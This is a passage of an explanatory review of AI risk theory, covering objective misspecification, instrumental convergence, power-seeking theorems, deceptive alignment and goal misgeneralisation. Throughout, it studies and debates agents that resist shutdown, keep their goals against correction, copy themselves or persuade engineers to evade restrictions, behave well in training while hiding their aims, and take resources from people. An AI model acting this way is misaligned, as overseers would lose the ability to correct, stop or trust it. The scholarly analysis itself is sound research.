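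The requirement depends on the first column only through its logarithm, so even a number as small as 1 in $10^{100}$ leaves it manageable. The number in the last row, written as a decimal, would have nearly five trillion zeros after the point. The requirement is inversely proportional to attainability, so making attainability a thousand times smaller makes the requirement a thousand times larger.

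Marklund and colleagues argue for something like the last row. They say that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, because an outcome is a long record of prompts, data and logs. Specifying that much is feasible, but any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable. A safe proxy would therefore have to cover perhaps millions or billions of records, and nobody can specify millions of terabytes of preferences.

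The terabyte estimate is the weaker part of this argument. The divergence depends on how hard it is to find some safe outcome, which may be much easier than specifying a particular one. If one record in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough to find one, however long the records were. The estimate holds only if safe records are so rare that finding any of them is nearly as hard as writing one out.

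Very low attainability is easier to believe. Suppose an outcome includes 62 yes-or-no details that the agent cannot control or predict, such as whether a user capitalises a certain word, and each is equally likely to go either way. The agent would then have at most about a 1 in $4.6\times10^{18}$ chance of producing that exact outcome. Even with a divergence of 2.3 bits, the requirement would exceed a million terabytes.

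### Do the assumptions hold?

Whether a user capitalises a word doesn't matter, but the theorem treats every such variation as a new outcome with its own value. It assumes that these values are independent, so learning that one record is safe reveals nothing about an almost identical record. Marklund and colleagues describe this as a limitation. Real objectives generalise. For example, a reward model that has learnt to penalise blackouts in one town will usually penalise them in another.

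A second theorem partially addresses this by sorting outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and values are independent between groups. The formula is the same, except that it uses the attainability of the most attainable group. The paper argues that grouping may not help much. If the environment is deterministic and all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable, the group is no more attainable than any of its members, so the requirement is as large as before.

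The condition that all members be equally attainable rules out the most useful kind of generalisation. If all the variations on those 62 details are put into one group, only one will match what the users actually do, so the members are not equally attainable, but the agent may well be able to attain the group as a whole. The attainability factor could then fall from billions of billions to nearly 1, and the requirement could fall to a few bits. Whether they fall that far depends on how little people care about the details an agent cannot control, and on whether a proxy learns to ignore the same details. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

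Because the attainability factor uses only the single most attainable outcome, one outcome that an agent can nearly always reach is enough to bring the factor close to 1. For example, an agent may nearly always be able to cut off its own inputs, so that its record stays blank for ever. If people can live with a blank record, an objective that rewards nothing else is short and safe, though useless. Any claim that virtually all objectives are dangerous has to make an exception for objectives like this.

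The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. The later paper gives reasons to doubt this, although it raises them for a different purpose. People have long improved the world to suit themselves, and still do, and evolution has fitted their needs to the planet. As Marklund and colleagues note, humans want oxygen and the Earth has it, though nobody chose the level. The theorem allows for some of this, because it lets inaction lead to good outcomes more often than by chance. But it does not allow good outcomes to be easier to reach than bad ones, as they presumably are in a world that already has farms, hospitals and working power stations. A link between what people want and what is attainable would probably reduce how much the proxy itself has to contain.

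The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly how each way of acting affects the chances of each outcome, and that it chooses the one that scores best on the proxy. Present systems meet neither assumption. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective when people use it. Some researchers worry that it might behave as if it were, but the theorem does not establish that.

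Marklund and colleagues' theory also assumes that the objective stays fixed from the start. An agent that keeps learning what people want could do better, because the designer can react to what it does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings. Marklund and colleagues consider this a promising remedy, though their theory does not cover it. *Extinction Risks from AI* gives a reason for caution, which is that continual training on human feedback is itself a form of optimisation, with long-term human approval as the target. An agent that found a way to get approval without deserving it would again be pursuing the wrong objective. Still, if designers can revise the objective every week, each version has to be safe for only a week, as long as nothing irreversible happens between revisions and the agent doesn't interfere with them.

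### A sufficient amount of information may still be unsafe

The theorem gives a necessary amount of information, but a proxy can contain far more and still be disastrous. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People value letting both trains go straight on at 0.9 and turning only one at 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which. Turning both makes them crash, which people value at 0. The agent assigns the same values to the first three arrangements but values the crash at 1.0, so it will cause a crash if it optimises.

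They generalise the example to any finite world. A proxy is catastrophic if optimising it strongly enough drives the true value to its minimum, whatever method the optimiser uses. Suppose testing guarantees that the agent's values differ from people's in at most a fraction $\beta$ of the possible states. If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test whenever $\beta \ge 1/N$, where $N$ is the number of states. Designers can rule this out only by allowing no errors. With 20 independent switches there are just over a million states, so even a guarantee of at most one error per million states would let a catastrophic proxy through.

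If people consider some states perfect, the proxy can be less accurate without causing a catastrophe. Values in this model cannot exceed 1, so a bad state cannot score higher than a perfect state that the proxy scores correctly. A catastrophic proxy must therefore also underrate every perfect state. If a quarter of all states are perfect, it has to be wrong about more than a quarter of all states.

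Cross and colleagues prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. Marklund and colleagues prove a theorem about averages over possible preferences and environments, which rules out a lucky exception less firmly but gives designers a better idea of what to expect. Errors that put the crash at the top of the list might be very rare among errors of the same size. But an optimiser searches for the top-ranked outcome, so one such error is enough to make it aim for the crash.

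### One dangerous amount of optimisation, or one for each goal?

All these results describe what happens when optimisation has no limit. The most general claim of this kind is that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it hard enough. *Extinction Risks from AI* calls this the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law and takes no position on whether it is true.

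People sometimes slide from this claim to a much stronger one. The difference is in the order of the quantifiers, the words "for every" and "there is". With $G$ for a goal and $O$ for an amount of optimisation, the claims are

$$\text{weak:}\quad \forall G\;\exists O:\ \text{pursuing } G \text{ with } O \text{ causes extinction}$$

$$\text{uniform:}\quad \exists O\;\forall G:\ \text{pursuing } G \text{ with } O \text{ causes extinction}$$

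where "for every goal" leaves out trivial goals and perfect ones. According to the weak claim, every imperfect goal has its own breaking point. A better goal may have a higher one, so designers could conceivably keep ahead by improving their objectives as systems become more capable. They might also get some warning, because results could start to deteriorate well before they became disastrous. According to the uniform claim, there is a single level of optimisation beyond which no realistic improvement in the goal helps.

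For a finite list of goals, the weak claim seems to imply the uniform one, since the largest of the breaking points should be dangerous for every goal on the list. But that amount could be far beyond anything a real system will ever reach. A developer needs to know the smallest dangerous amount for the particular goal in use, which neither claim specifies. Someone who thinks AI poses no real danger can consistently accept the weak claim.

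The theorem of Marklund and colleagues does not give this number either, because it applies to a perfectly capable agent. The same paper proves that limits on capability can make a poor proxy useful, but it does not identify the point at which a real system becomes dangerous.

### What a model would need in order to show the risk

An exact mathematical model may still be unable to test an argument. *Extinction Risks from AI* gives the example of an argument that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot test that argument.

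The paper applies the same reasoning to a four-step argument for extinction. First, people will specify their values imperfectly. Second, an agent with a misspecified goal will have reasons to disrupt its environment, because it can take almost anything apart for resources. Third, people depend on that environment, so extreme disruption would kill them. Fourth, restrictions will fail against a powerful enough agent. For example, a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle might persuade a person to act for it, upload a copy of itself over the wireless network, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody had thought of.

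A model that can test this argument must therefore have several features:

- The things people care about must be built out of simpler parts. A model in which the agent chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" has assumed away the difficulty of specifying them.
- The agent must be able to modify or dismantle virtually everything in the environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. The CoastRunners boat race fails here, even if a crash counts as the death of the boat's captain.
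- The agent must have some way round its restrictions. For example, the environment might contain other agents that respond to it, let it copy itself, or work in ways that its designers do not know about.

The model's builders must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate. Otherwise, anyone could prove the claim by modeling a world in which every action ends in disaster.

To prove anything rigorously, experts must also find a near-optimal strategy for each goal and show that it is near-optimal. They can do this for some variants of poker and for simple decision problems, but not for the real world. Every feature on the list makes this harder, and experts can't do it in any of the paper's example environments for those features. The paper concludes that human extinction caused by AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", because a model simple enough to analyse may be too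 simple to contain the danger, and a direct experiment might mean building the dangerous system.

This weakens the sceptical argument that a real risk would have produced a convincing proof by now. But it isn't evidence that the risk exists, because such models can't be used to prove a danger or rule it out. The conclusion also depends on the judgement that these features are together too complicated to analyse, which the paper presents as a possibility but doesn't prove.

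The paper does allow parts of the problem to be studied separately, and the information theorem is best understood as a study of one part. Its outcomes are only labels with values attached, so it includes nothing for an agent to dismantle and no people who could die or object. It can therefore test the step about specifying values, by showing how much an objective might have to contain, but not whether an agent with the wrong objective would have reason to dismantle the world.

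## Why would such a system gather resources and resist being stopped?

An agent with the wrong objective can do far more damage if it controls a lot of computers, money or machinery, and if nobody can switch it off. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that most highly capable systems would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off even if nobody gave them those goals, because both help with almost any other goal. In 2012 Bostrom refined this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental goals, meaning goals that an agent pursues because they help it achieve another goal.

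The argument assumes that the agent predicts the results of its actions and picks the action that best serves its objective. The argument doesn't depend on the agent having a survival instinct or a desire to dominate.

### Five goals that help with most others

Bostrom proposed five such goals, which the philosopher Gallow lists in *Instrumental Divergence*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, explain several of them using an agent that makes paperclips:

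- Self-preservation: the agent predicts that there will be fewer paperclips if someone destroys it. It therefore has a reason to stay in operation, even if it places no value on its own existence.
- Goal preservation: if people gave the agent a different goal, it would stop making paperclips. Judged by its present goal, that is a loss.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning finds better plans, whatever the plans are for.
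- Technological advancement: better machines and techniques turn the same materials into more paperclips, or more of anything else.
- Resource acquisition: matter, energy, money and computing power all allow the agent to do things it otherwise couldn't.

The coding agent on the power grid could have similar reasons. Suppose it has disconnected the district with old cables, and its objective covers all future outages. An engineer who switches the agent off will probably reconnect the district, and the outages will return. The agent would score better if it could prevent this. If its objective covered only this week's outages, it would have much less reason to interfere with what the engineer did next month.

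### What exactly does the thesis claim?

People use "instrumental convergence" for claims of very different strength:

- The usefulness claim: some resources would help with most goals.
- The taking claim: a system will take those resources, or keep itself running, against people's wishes.
- The disempowerment claim: it will take so much that people permanently lose control of their future.

The paperclip reasoning supports the claim that these goals are useful. Bostrom concludes from this that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, but Gallow objects that this does not follow. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many goals, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because that would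 only delay the milk.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) draws nearly the same three-way distinction. Thorstad, also a philosopher, says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He has plenty of uses for the money, but he would not do it because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice one for a large gain in another.

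Even the usefulness claim needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, as *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out. The paper considers two existing accounts, one based on probability and one on fit, and argues that neither supports the dangerous form of the thesis. This is a problem for a general theory more than for ordinary cases, since an agent that needs electricity to run has some use for it on any reasonable account.

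### Would an indifferent agent leave people alone?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built one of the earliest formal models of the argument. It divides the universe into regions. At each step, an agent allocates resources to the regions and takes an action in each, and the resources it allocates determine which actions are available. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent tries to maximise its utility, which is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region:

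$$U(s)=\sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The system is indifferent to region $i$ if $U_i$ is the same for every state of that region. Would it then leave the region alone?

Whether the agent takes resources from the region depends on whether the region offers a "cheap lunch", a plan that produces extra resources and eventually replaces any it uses. Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to make but later return it. Let $u$ be the best result the agent can achieve elsewhere without the region's resources, and $U^*$ a result it could achieve elsewhere with them. If $U^*>u$, the agent takes something from the region under every optimal strategy.

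Caring about the region may not be enough to protect it. If its state can change the agent's utility by at most $\Delta$, every optimal strategy still extracts something whenever

$$U^* > u+\Delta$$

Suppose an agent can reach a utility of 100 without touching a wetland, and the wetland's condition can change its utility by at most 5. If using the wetland's resources would raise the utility it gets elsewhere to 110, every optimal strategy takes something from the wetland. If using them would raise it only to 103, the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent takes anything from the wetland.

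In a toy example, each region is a row of bits, each of which can be 0, 1 or X. An agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and turns the bit permanently into X. It can also use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or back. Its utility is the number of 1s, with some regions counting for more than others. Suppose people live in a region of three bits to which the agent is indifferent, and there are three 0s elsewhere. The agent burns all three of the people's bits and uses the energy to turn the 0s into 1s. In general, if there are enough 0s elsewhere, it leaves at most one bit unburned in the region it doesn't care about.

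A powerful AI could use the Earth's resources as well as the much greater energy available in space. Anyone who argues that it would leave the Earth alone has to show that collecting the Earth's resources would use more than it would yield. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that implausible, since each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day.

Other writers expect capable systems to behave well because trade and cooperation are also useful for most goals. In this model, an agent trades only while trading gets it more than taking resources would. This gives people some protection as long as the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

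Thorstad finds the result for indifferent agents unsurprising. He compares it to his own treatment of coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds every morning. He also points out that the model's builders choose how much each region counts. If designers made the people's region count for a lot, the agent would move resources into it.

The toy example contains a partial reply. When the people's region counts for a lot, the agent turns many of its bits into 1s and burns the rest, which is good for the people only if they want 1s. The agent therefore has to value the right things about the region, and how much information about people's wishes an objective must contain to achieve that is already in dispute. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that human preferences are complicated and unrelated to the agent's, but Thorstad is right that their theorems do not prove this.

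The model supports the claim that an agent would take resources if it cares little about people and can easily overpower them. In the toy example, it also comes close to supporting the claim that such an agent would disempower people. It does not show that anyone will build such an agent. The model also assumes that the agent can find the best possible strategy, and it can represent self-preservation only crudely because it places the agent outside the universe the agent acts on.

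### Shutdown against three other endings

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what agents would do under most possible objectives, without assuming that the agents are indifferent to people. In its model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward for each one it visits. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

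Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left branch ends in shutdown, which it can never leave. The right branch leads to a junction, from which it can go on to A, B or C and stay there for ever. The agent is patient, so only the reward in its final state matters. If the four rewards are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, each ending is equally likely to have the highest one. The best policy therefore goes right unless shutdown has the highest reward:

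$$P(\text{avoid shutdown})=\frac{3}{4}$$

Shutdown has the same average reward as A, B or C, so nothing here makes the agent averse to it. The agent usually goes right only because three of the four endings are there. With nine endings on the right, it would avoid shutdown nine times in ten.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it as

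$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for already being in that state, because the agent cannot affect it. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction turns a total into an average per step. The expectation is over possible rewards. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, power is 0.75 at the junction, where the agent can pick the best of three endings, and 0.5 in shutdown, where it has no choice.

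The answer could depend on the distribution of the rewards, so Turner and colleagues avoid choosing one. They start with any set of rewards and count the ways to rearrange them. Suppose the rewards are 10, 7, 3 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four endings, and shutdown gets the 10 in six. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of A, B or C in each of those six produces the other 18, all of which favour going right.

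Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain symmetry conditions, at least as many arrangements favour avoiding shutdown as favour entering it. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) strengthen this result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. If each arrangement that favours shutdown can be paired with its own set of $n$ arrangements that favour something else, and none of these sets overlap, then arrangements favouring something else outnumber those favouring shutdown by at least $n$ to 1. In the small case $n$ is 3, which gives three-quarters again.

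The result for shutdown depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that considers only the next step compares shutdown with the junction itself, so it avoids shutdown only half the time. Keeping options open is also not always harmful. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to break the vase immediately, because doing so would leave the robot with fewer options.

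For agents of this idealised kind, the result supports the usefulness claim and part of the taking claim. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. But in the small case, the agent chooses freely whether to enter shutdown and has no people to resist, whereas in the real world resistance might be difficult or have downsides for the agent. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

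### Trained systems are neither optimal nor random

Turner and Tadepalli argue that these results do not require optimal policies, replying to a common complaint that real systems do not follow them. The results depend on whether a system is retargetable, which means that changing its settings, such as the rewards in training, can switch it from one group of outcomes to another. In the small case, even a program that ignores the rewards and picks an ending at random avoids shutdown three times in four. A program that always chooses shutdown is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

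Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores rooms and collects treasure. DQN, an early learning algorithm, explores so poorly that it never leaves the first room, whatever rewards are assigned to the items. Suppose a better algorithm can reach a few more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key there earns more than the sword, swapping the two rewards will make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training methods will usually be more retargetable. If so, the objection about optimality will weaken as training improves.

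A stronger objection is that developers do not choose objectives at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with his own values. He assigns 1 to helping an old lady across the street, −100 to robbing her, −150 to blackmailing her and −500 to murdering her. Of the 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four acts, 18 favour a crime, the same as in the small case. This does not show that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, because upbringing does not assign values at random. Adding more crimes to the list does not make him more likely to commit one either.

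Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but they think it may be hard to find rewards that give no incentive to seek power in harmful ways. Another reply does not rely on counting objectives. Developers train agents to complete tasks, and an agent that is switched off usually completes nothing. Under a randomly drawn objective, shutdown is as likely to rank well as any other ending, but when an agent is scored on completed tasks, shutdown often ranks near the bottom. Non-random objectives could therefore give an agent more reason to avoid shutdown than random ones do, unless developers also reward it for accepting shutdown. Finding out what trained models do in such situations takes experiments, such as the shutdown and blackmail tests that researchers have run on them.

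Thorstad also objects to how the theorems count states. He imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, such as counting sheep in various ways. If nine of these replaced shutdown in the small case, there would be 12 endings and the agent would choose to count sheep three times in four. Either developers could remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that all nine states are much the same. But if it would see that, we can infer little about its choice from the number of states, which undermines the original result too.

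A defender can reply that A, B and C might differ in ways that matter to many goals, such as how many paperclips exist, while different ways of counting sheep do not. This is a reasonable claim, but it is about which goals agents are likely to have. The argument then needs evidence about training, which counting all possible rewards had seemed to make unnecessary.

### How strong is the bias if goals are random?

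Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are drawn at random, and asks what a rational agent with such desires would do. The agent, called Sia, has a number for how much she wants each way the world could turn out. Each number is drawn independently, with the same average, and is as likely to be above that average as below it. Sia may care about how she gets a result as well as the result itself.

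In a single decision, she is then exactly as likely to prefer any act to any other as the reverse. This applies to a choice between seizing a power station and dancing the Macarena. With three or more options, differences can appear. If her desires follow a normal distribution, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Gallow measures this by

$$\|P_A\|=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

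where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that act $A$ leads to world $W$. An act with one certain result scores 1, while an act with four equally likely results scores 0.5. Averaging over several results evens out how much she wants them, so the expected value of an uncertain act is less often extreme. A predictable act is more often the best option, and more often the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the chances of choosing them are about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

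Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance. Cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance, because Sia cannot predict what she would choose afterwards. But the same mathematics is not completely reassuring, because when Sia chooses between three acts, she has at least a 25 percent chance of choosing each one, no matter how terrible it is for anyone else.

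Two further biases appear when one decision leads to another. One is that Sia tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she can either choose freely between two prizes later or change her desires so that she will choose the first. Keeping her desires gets her whichever prize she prefers, while changing them gets her one fixed result. If all the values are drawn from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better two times in three, because the best of two draws usually beats a single draw.

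For the same reason, she tends to choose options that leave her more options later. Suppose a game offers her a different prize each day and ends when she takes one. She will probably not take the first prize, because she would have to prefer it to all the later ones.

This bias can work against self-preservation. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so if her desires are random, she will usually prefer to play, even though she has a one in six chance of dying each time.

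One reply is that Gallow's result for single decisions cannot count against instrumental convergence, because instrumental goals matter for what they make possible later, and Sia has no later decisions in which to use what she gains. Gallow does find a bias towards keeping options open in sequences of decisions, and in cases like the small one it can become very strong as the number of options grows.

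The reply shows that "weak bias" does not fairly describe every decision, but not that Sia is likely to harm anyone. Gallow points out that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to say either. Getting rid of people might also leave Sia with fewer choices, since other decision-makers tend to create more choices.

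Gallow's results support parts of the claim that gathering resources and avoiding being stopped are useful for many objectives. They also support a limited tendency to pursue a few of these goals. They do not show that an agent would actually take resources or resist being stopped without more information about its desires and the decision it faces.

### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. It also matters for safety, because developers need to be able to correct a system's objective. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality doesn't require a system to preserve its goals.

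They distinguish choosing suitable means to one's goals from having good reasons for the goals themselves. Instrumental convergence concerns only the choice of means. An agent is irrational in this sense if it has a goal and fails to take the steps that the goal requires. If the paperclip agent abandons its goal and then makes no paperclips, it is not irrational in this sense, because it no longer has that goal. They argue that abandoning the goal is not such a failure either.

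A reader in the forum discussion *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replied that an AI may well judge every later state by the values it has now. In symbols, it would maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big]$$

where $V_{t_0}$ stands for its values at the start and $s_t$ for the state of the world at each later time $t$. If it predicts that a change of goal will lead to fewer paperclips, the change scores badly before it happens, and the agent has a reason to prevent it. Another contributor to the discussion thought that the dispute was mainly about the word "goal", since the agents to fear are those that care about an outcome in the way that Gandhi cared about avoiding murder.

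The reply is convincing for agents of this kind, though it does not refute the paper's claim about what rationality requires. A person can have a lasting concern for an outcome and later lose it without being irrational. For safety, the practical question is whether training produces agents that evaluate the distant future by their present objectives. An agent that considers only its current action lacks this reason to protect its goal. The timing problem therefore weakens any argument that *all* rational agents will resist correction, but an argument about long-range planners still holds.

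### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

The disempowerment claim has the least support. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad argues that resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try.

A defender could answer that people who can switch an agent off are an obstacle to almost any objective, so the agent would benefit from removing their control. Thorstad accepts that this answer would hold if the agent thought it had to disempower humanity to avoid shutdown. But the agent could usually avoid shutdown by doing something much smaller, such as copying itself to another computer or persuading one engineer to leave it running. These steps could still be dangerous. They would satisfy the taking claim and might make later steps easier, but the agent would need a separate reason for each later step.

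Thorstad also asks how wrong an agent's values would have to be for it to accept the disempowerment of humanity. An agent that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but only trivially. To accept disempowerment, an agent would have to place far too little weight on that loss, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighed the loss. Thorstad doubts that ordinary training errors would go this far. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

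The answer shows that the model could recognise a bad plan when someone described it. It is weaker evidence of what an agent would do after weeks of work, when no one has described the plan and each step looks like progress. The 2024 paper separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and says that anyone who expects a superintelligent agent to lack either must justify that expectation. That is fair, but a developer who relies on the agent having both also needs evidence.

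An agent with an open-ended objective has a reason to keep taking resources as long as they bring any net gain, while an agent with a limited objective usually doesn't. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares' toy universe can use more energy as long as there is another 0 to turn into a 1, but the agent sent for milk is finished when it delivers the milk. The disempowerment claim is therefore most plausible for agents that have open-ended objectives, place little weight on human control, and are capable enough to take over easily. Neither the theorems nor Thorstad's objections establish whether training will produce such agents.

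## Do trained AI systems pursue objectives in this way?

Training selects for high scores, but the trained system does not necessarily pursue them. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced people who like sugar and use contraception. Reinforcement learning similarly strengthens whatever a model did before it scored well. The resulting system could pursue the score, pursue something else that usually came with the score, or have a large collection of habits with no overall aim.

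A collection of habits can do harm too, but most of the arguments about power-seeking would not apply to it.

People can describe almost anything as pursuing a goal, even a thermostat, so a more demanding test is to change the system's circumstances. A system that pursues a goal should look for another route when its usual one is blocked, and should drop an action that no longer serves the goal. A system acting out of habit is more likely to carry on as before. Behaviour in one fixed scenario is rarely enough to distinguish the two, especially in language models, which may just be imitating what people or fictional characters do in similar situations.

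### Learned optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced much of the vocabulary for this dispute in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They use "optimiser" only for a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. By this definition, the finished boat-race program may not have been an optimiser either.

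Training is an optimiser, because it searches for parameters that score well. If a model with those parameters also carries out a search, there are two optimisers, and they may have different objectives. Hubinger and colleagues call the learned one a mesa-optimiser.

In symbols, training looks for parameters $\theta$ that satisfy

$$\theta^* \in \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\hat r(x,\pi_\theta(x))\big]$$

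where $D$ is the range of situations in training, $\pi_\theta(x)$ is what the model does in situation $x$, and $\hat r$ is the reward. Only behaviour within $D$ affects the result. Two models with different objectives get the same score if those objectives recommend the same actions in every training situation, and they may come apart only in a situation that training did not cover.

A developer could therefore write a perfect reward and still get a system with the wrong objective. In the clinic and the power grid, the score is a proxy that doesn't fully match what people want. A learned optimiser can add a second mismatch by pursuing something other than the score.

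Hubinger and colleagues also described a possibility they called deceptive alignment. If a learned optimiser cares about the distant future and understands that training could change its objective, it has a reason to score well during training and act on its own objective later. This is Bostrom's goal preservation applied to training. If deceptive alignment occurred, good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of a good objective.

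### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the gap with a program they trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the far end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

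This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but departs from the intended one in new situations. Unlike in the boat race, the reward matched what the researchers wanted. They rewarded the program for getting the coin, and it earned nothing by running past.

The program may not have been a learned optimiser in Hubinger's sense, since a set of habits such as "keep going right and jump over things" would produce the same behaviour. The experiment shows that a system can keep its skills while no longer pursuing the intended goal, but it doesn't show that anything inside the program was searching for the end of the level.

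Moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels largely fixed the problem. The researchers could do this because they knew which two things coincided in training. For a coding agent, finishing a task coincides with passing the test, except where the test has a fault. A developer who doesn't know about the fault can't easily build a training example that separates the two.

### Counting the possible goals

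Some writers have argued that AI systems are likely to learn a wrong goal because there are so many wrong goals. Carlsmith discussed a version of this argument in a 2023 report on scheming, which means planning to gain power while deceiving people about one's aims. According to this version, training is more likely to produce a schemer than an honest system because almost any long-term goal would give a schemer a reason to behave well in training, while far fewer goals fit an honest system.

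Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), because the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise at all. Suppose a network has learned to sort its training images into ten classes, and a researcher shows it 100 new ones. There are $10^{100}$ ways to label the new images, all compatible with a perfect record in training, and only one is entirely right. Counting the alternatives would lead us to expect the network to fail, yet real networks label most new images correctly. Training strongly favours some of the functions that fit the data over others, so the number of alternatives is weak evidence of which one it will find.

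The objection resembles Thorstad's complaint that upbringing does not assign values at random. It defeats any argument that treats all goals as equally likely, but not the looser argument that nobody should be confident of getting the intended goal if several different goals would fit the training. Carlsmith puts more weight on the looser argument, though he considers experiments the most promising source of evidence.

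CoinRun makes Belrose and Pope's reply less reassuring. The program generalised well by the usual standard, since it handled levels it had never seen. But two features had always appeared together in training, and it learned the wrong one. Knowing that a network usually generalises well does not let a developer predict which of two such features it will learn.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

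Another reason for doubt is that AI systems often fail in ways that serve no goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of AI failure is of this kind. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, or in its fellowship programme.

Suppose two models each answer the same multiple-choice question 30 times, and both always get it wrong. One picks B every time. The other spreads its answers over A, B and D. The first model's error is mostly bias, meaning that its typical answer is wrong, and much more of the second model's error is variance, meaning that its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The total is

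$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

and the researchers define error-incoherence as the share that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

where $i$ runs over the questions. A score of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means that its mistakes are entirely inconsistent. A system that competently pursued the wrong objective should score near 0.

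Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers train these reasoning models by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The tasks included science questions, questions about AI safety, and repairs to real software, checked by automatic tests. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on the questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions.

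Those tend to be the harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes incoherence, because a model that gets confused may both write more and answer erratically. When the researchers instead gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

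Model size had mixed effects on consistency. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it over many steps.

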